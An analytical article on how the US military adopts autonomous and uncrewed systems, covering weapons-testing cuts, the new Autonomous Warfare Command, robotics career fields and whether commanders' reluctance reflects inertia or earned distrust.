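During the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. A defence official who works on AI told Steckler about the delay, but Steckler does not identify the ship or the software. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, which left the captain with little basis for trusting the system.

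The captain may also have been right to postpone the update. A crew expecting missile attacks has good reason to keep software that works, and an update can introduce new faults. THAAD, an American missile-defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. Whether postponing was wise depends on how well the Navy had tested the update and what the captain knew about the results, neither of which is public.

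The Pentagon has since reduced its capacity to produce such evidence. US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 the department ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent to the office's budget. The services also test their own weapons, so total capacity fell by less. But two former directors of testing warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

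A few successful trials are weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails one time in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row, but practically no chance of passing 50. Autonomous systems need especially many trials because they may fail only in certain weather or against certain tricks. Steckler cites US Marines who got past an AI camera by disguising themselves as trees or moving about inside cardboard boxes.

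Ukraine has cut testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone with a pilot, because the unit soon sees the failure and loses little. But a captain might discover a fault in a ship's defences only when a missile is already on its way. Cutting tests may therefore speed up purchases of complex systems while making commanders slower to use them.

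### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Hegseth has responded to slow adoption with a new headquarters under a four-star general or admiral. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Three months earlier, he had consolidated the department's uncrewed and autonomous systems under another new office.

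The Autonomous Warfare Command would have "service-like authorities" and combine buying and operations so that troops, engineers and companies could adapt equipment quickly. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an interim team called Project Agincourt will spend a year preparing the command. Owen West, on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems.

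On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior leaders a one-page memo, which Vincent obtained. It set these deadlines:

- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and its service-like authorities.
- **7 January 2027:** nominate the first permanent commander.
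- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability.

A new combatant command needs authorisation in law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create one for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. If Congress does not act, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The command's start-up funds depend on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

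According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser want to judge success by how quickly troops get a solution to a field problem that they can use at scale. Speed alone would be a poor measure. The first Apache-Shadow squadron would have scored well because it was in Iraq within months of forming. Also counting how many units still chose to use the equipment two years later would have exposed the problem.

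### Whether the new posts save people

The mission statement in the November memo covers cheap uncrewed systems, combat power and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention reducing the number of people. The command will probably need more people at first, because each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). US Southern Command had already established its own autonomous warfare command in April (U.S. Southern Command, 2026, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*).

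A service can limit the growth by converting an existing headquarters, as the Army is doing to create its component, a command for autonomous systems (Myers (2026), in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*). An Army memo of 1 October ordered the command and put one office in charge of buying the most important autonomous systems (Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). A three-star general will lead the command, which will start with systems for corps, the large formations above divisions (Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*).

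Suppose the joint command needs 1,000 people and each of five service components needs 200. The department would need 2,000 more people if every post were new, or 1,000 if all the services converted existing staffs. To offset even those 1,000 posts, common controls and training would have to remove one person from each of 1,000 drone teams. This is possible if the forces buy drones in very large numbers, but nobody has published an estimate.

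A single command could also remove duplicated work. Under Replicator, the earlier drone programme, one office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its munition. But centralisation does not guarantee efficiency. The F-35 fighter has had a joint office since 2001 and has still faced more than a decade of delays. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* criticises the near-simultaneous creation of the Space Force and US Space Command in 2019, because it gave a service chief and a four-star commander the same mission. The Autonomous Warfare Command could create a similar overlap with the services, whose staffs would spend time negotiating with it.

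The new career fields will add specialists before they reduce the need for operators. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first ten warrant officers graduated as robotics technicians on 2 October, after a 19-week course in AI, coding, drones, ground robots and electronic warfare. They will advise brigade and Special Forces group commanders on how to use robots. They are support staff, since a brigade with a technician still needs people to fly and repair its drones.

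Ten robotics technicians are very few compared with the hundreds of soldiers who joined the space operations field in the same round of changes, according to *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026). Training 200 technicians in back-to-back courses of ten would take the Army more than seven years. The Army says it will expand the scheme, and one of the first graduates is already teaching the next group. Steckler objects that the technicians will not serve below brigade level, where soldiers use the drones.

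A good technician could still save labour by telling a commander which machines not to take. Persuading the Apache squadrons to give up their Shadow drones in 2017, for example, would have freed whole platoons of operators and mechanics. But this works only if the commander listens to specialists who report bad news, and the Army's aviation branch did not reward people for reporting it.

The Army is more likely to cut posts where it closes crewed units. In February 2024 it cancelled its planned scout helicopter, and the chief of staff, General Randy George, said in a press release quoted by Defense One that aerial reconnaissance "has fundamentally changed". In May 2025 the Army said it would cut one air cavalry squadron from each active combat aviation brigade, according to The War Horse. Steckler reports that the Army is cutting 6,500 aviation posts over two years.

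Steckler wants the Army to pay some of those aviators to move into drone units, because they already understand airspace and quick tactical decisions. If 4,000 moved into new posts, the Army would gain experienced drone leaders but save only 2,500 posts. The Shadow's operators and maintainers have also kept their posts for now. According to the U.S. Army's *2-13th Aviation Regiment takes off into the future*, unit commanders may decide how to use them, for example by placing operators with smaller drones in infantry platoons.

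### Inertia or earned distrust

Those who see commanders' caution as inertia can point to deaths caused by delay. US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and according to Steckler, hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of years of delay. Even in Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones and later fibre-optic ones, partly because the drones looked low-tech, and accepted them only when frontline units demanded them. On this view, a commander who waits for proof is also taking a risk, because soldiers keep doing dangerous work that a machine could do.

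Those who see commanders' reluctance as earned distrust can cite equipment that failed after a hurried introduction. Commanders who have lived through such failures have reason to be wary of sales demonstrations. In Vietnam, marines had to rely on early M-16 rifles that were prone to failure. The B-29 bomber of the Second World War, which entered production before testing was complete, lost more aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. More recently, the Navy grounded its Fire Scout uncrewed helicopters for months after a series of accidents in 2020.

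The Shadow programme supports both views. Units distrusted the drone and left it behind because they had tried it and knew its faults, while inertia led their superiors to keep the programme going even though the drone did not work. More pressure on units to adopt drones would have made the problem worse.

A refusal based on experience usually comes with a reason that can be checked. Testers can measure whether a drone is unable to fly in wind that an Apache can handle, and engineers may be able to fix the problem. The objection that a helicopter has always done the job gives them nothing to test or fix. Steckler proposes anonymous reports and promotion rules that reward candour. The 25th Infantry Division already has a 13-person team that builds and tests its own drones. If units could return a system and explain why in writing, without harming their officers' careers, the Pentagon would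 learn which machines to repair, which to abandon and which commanders had not tried them.
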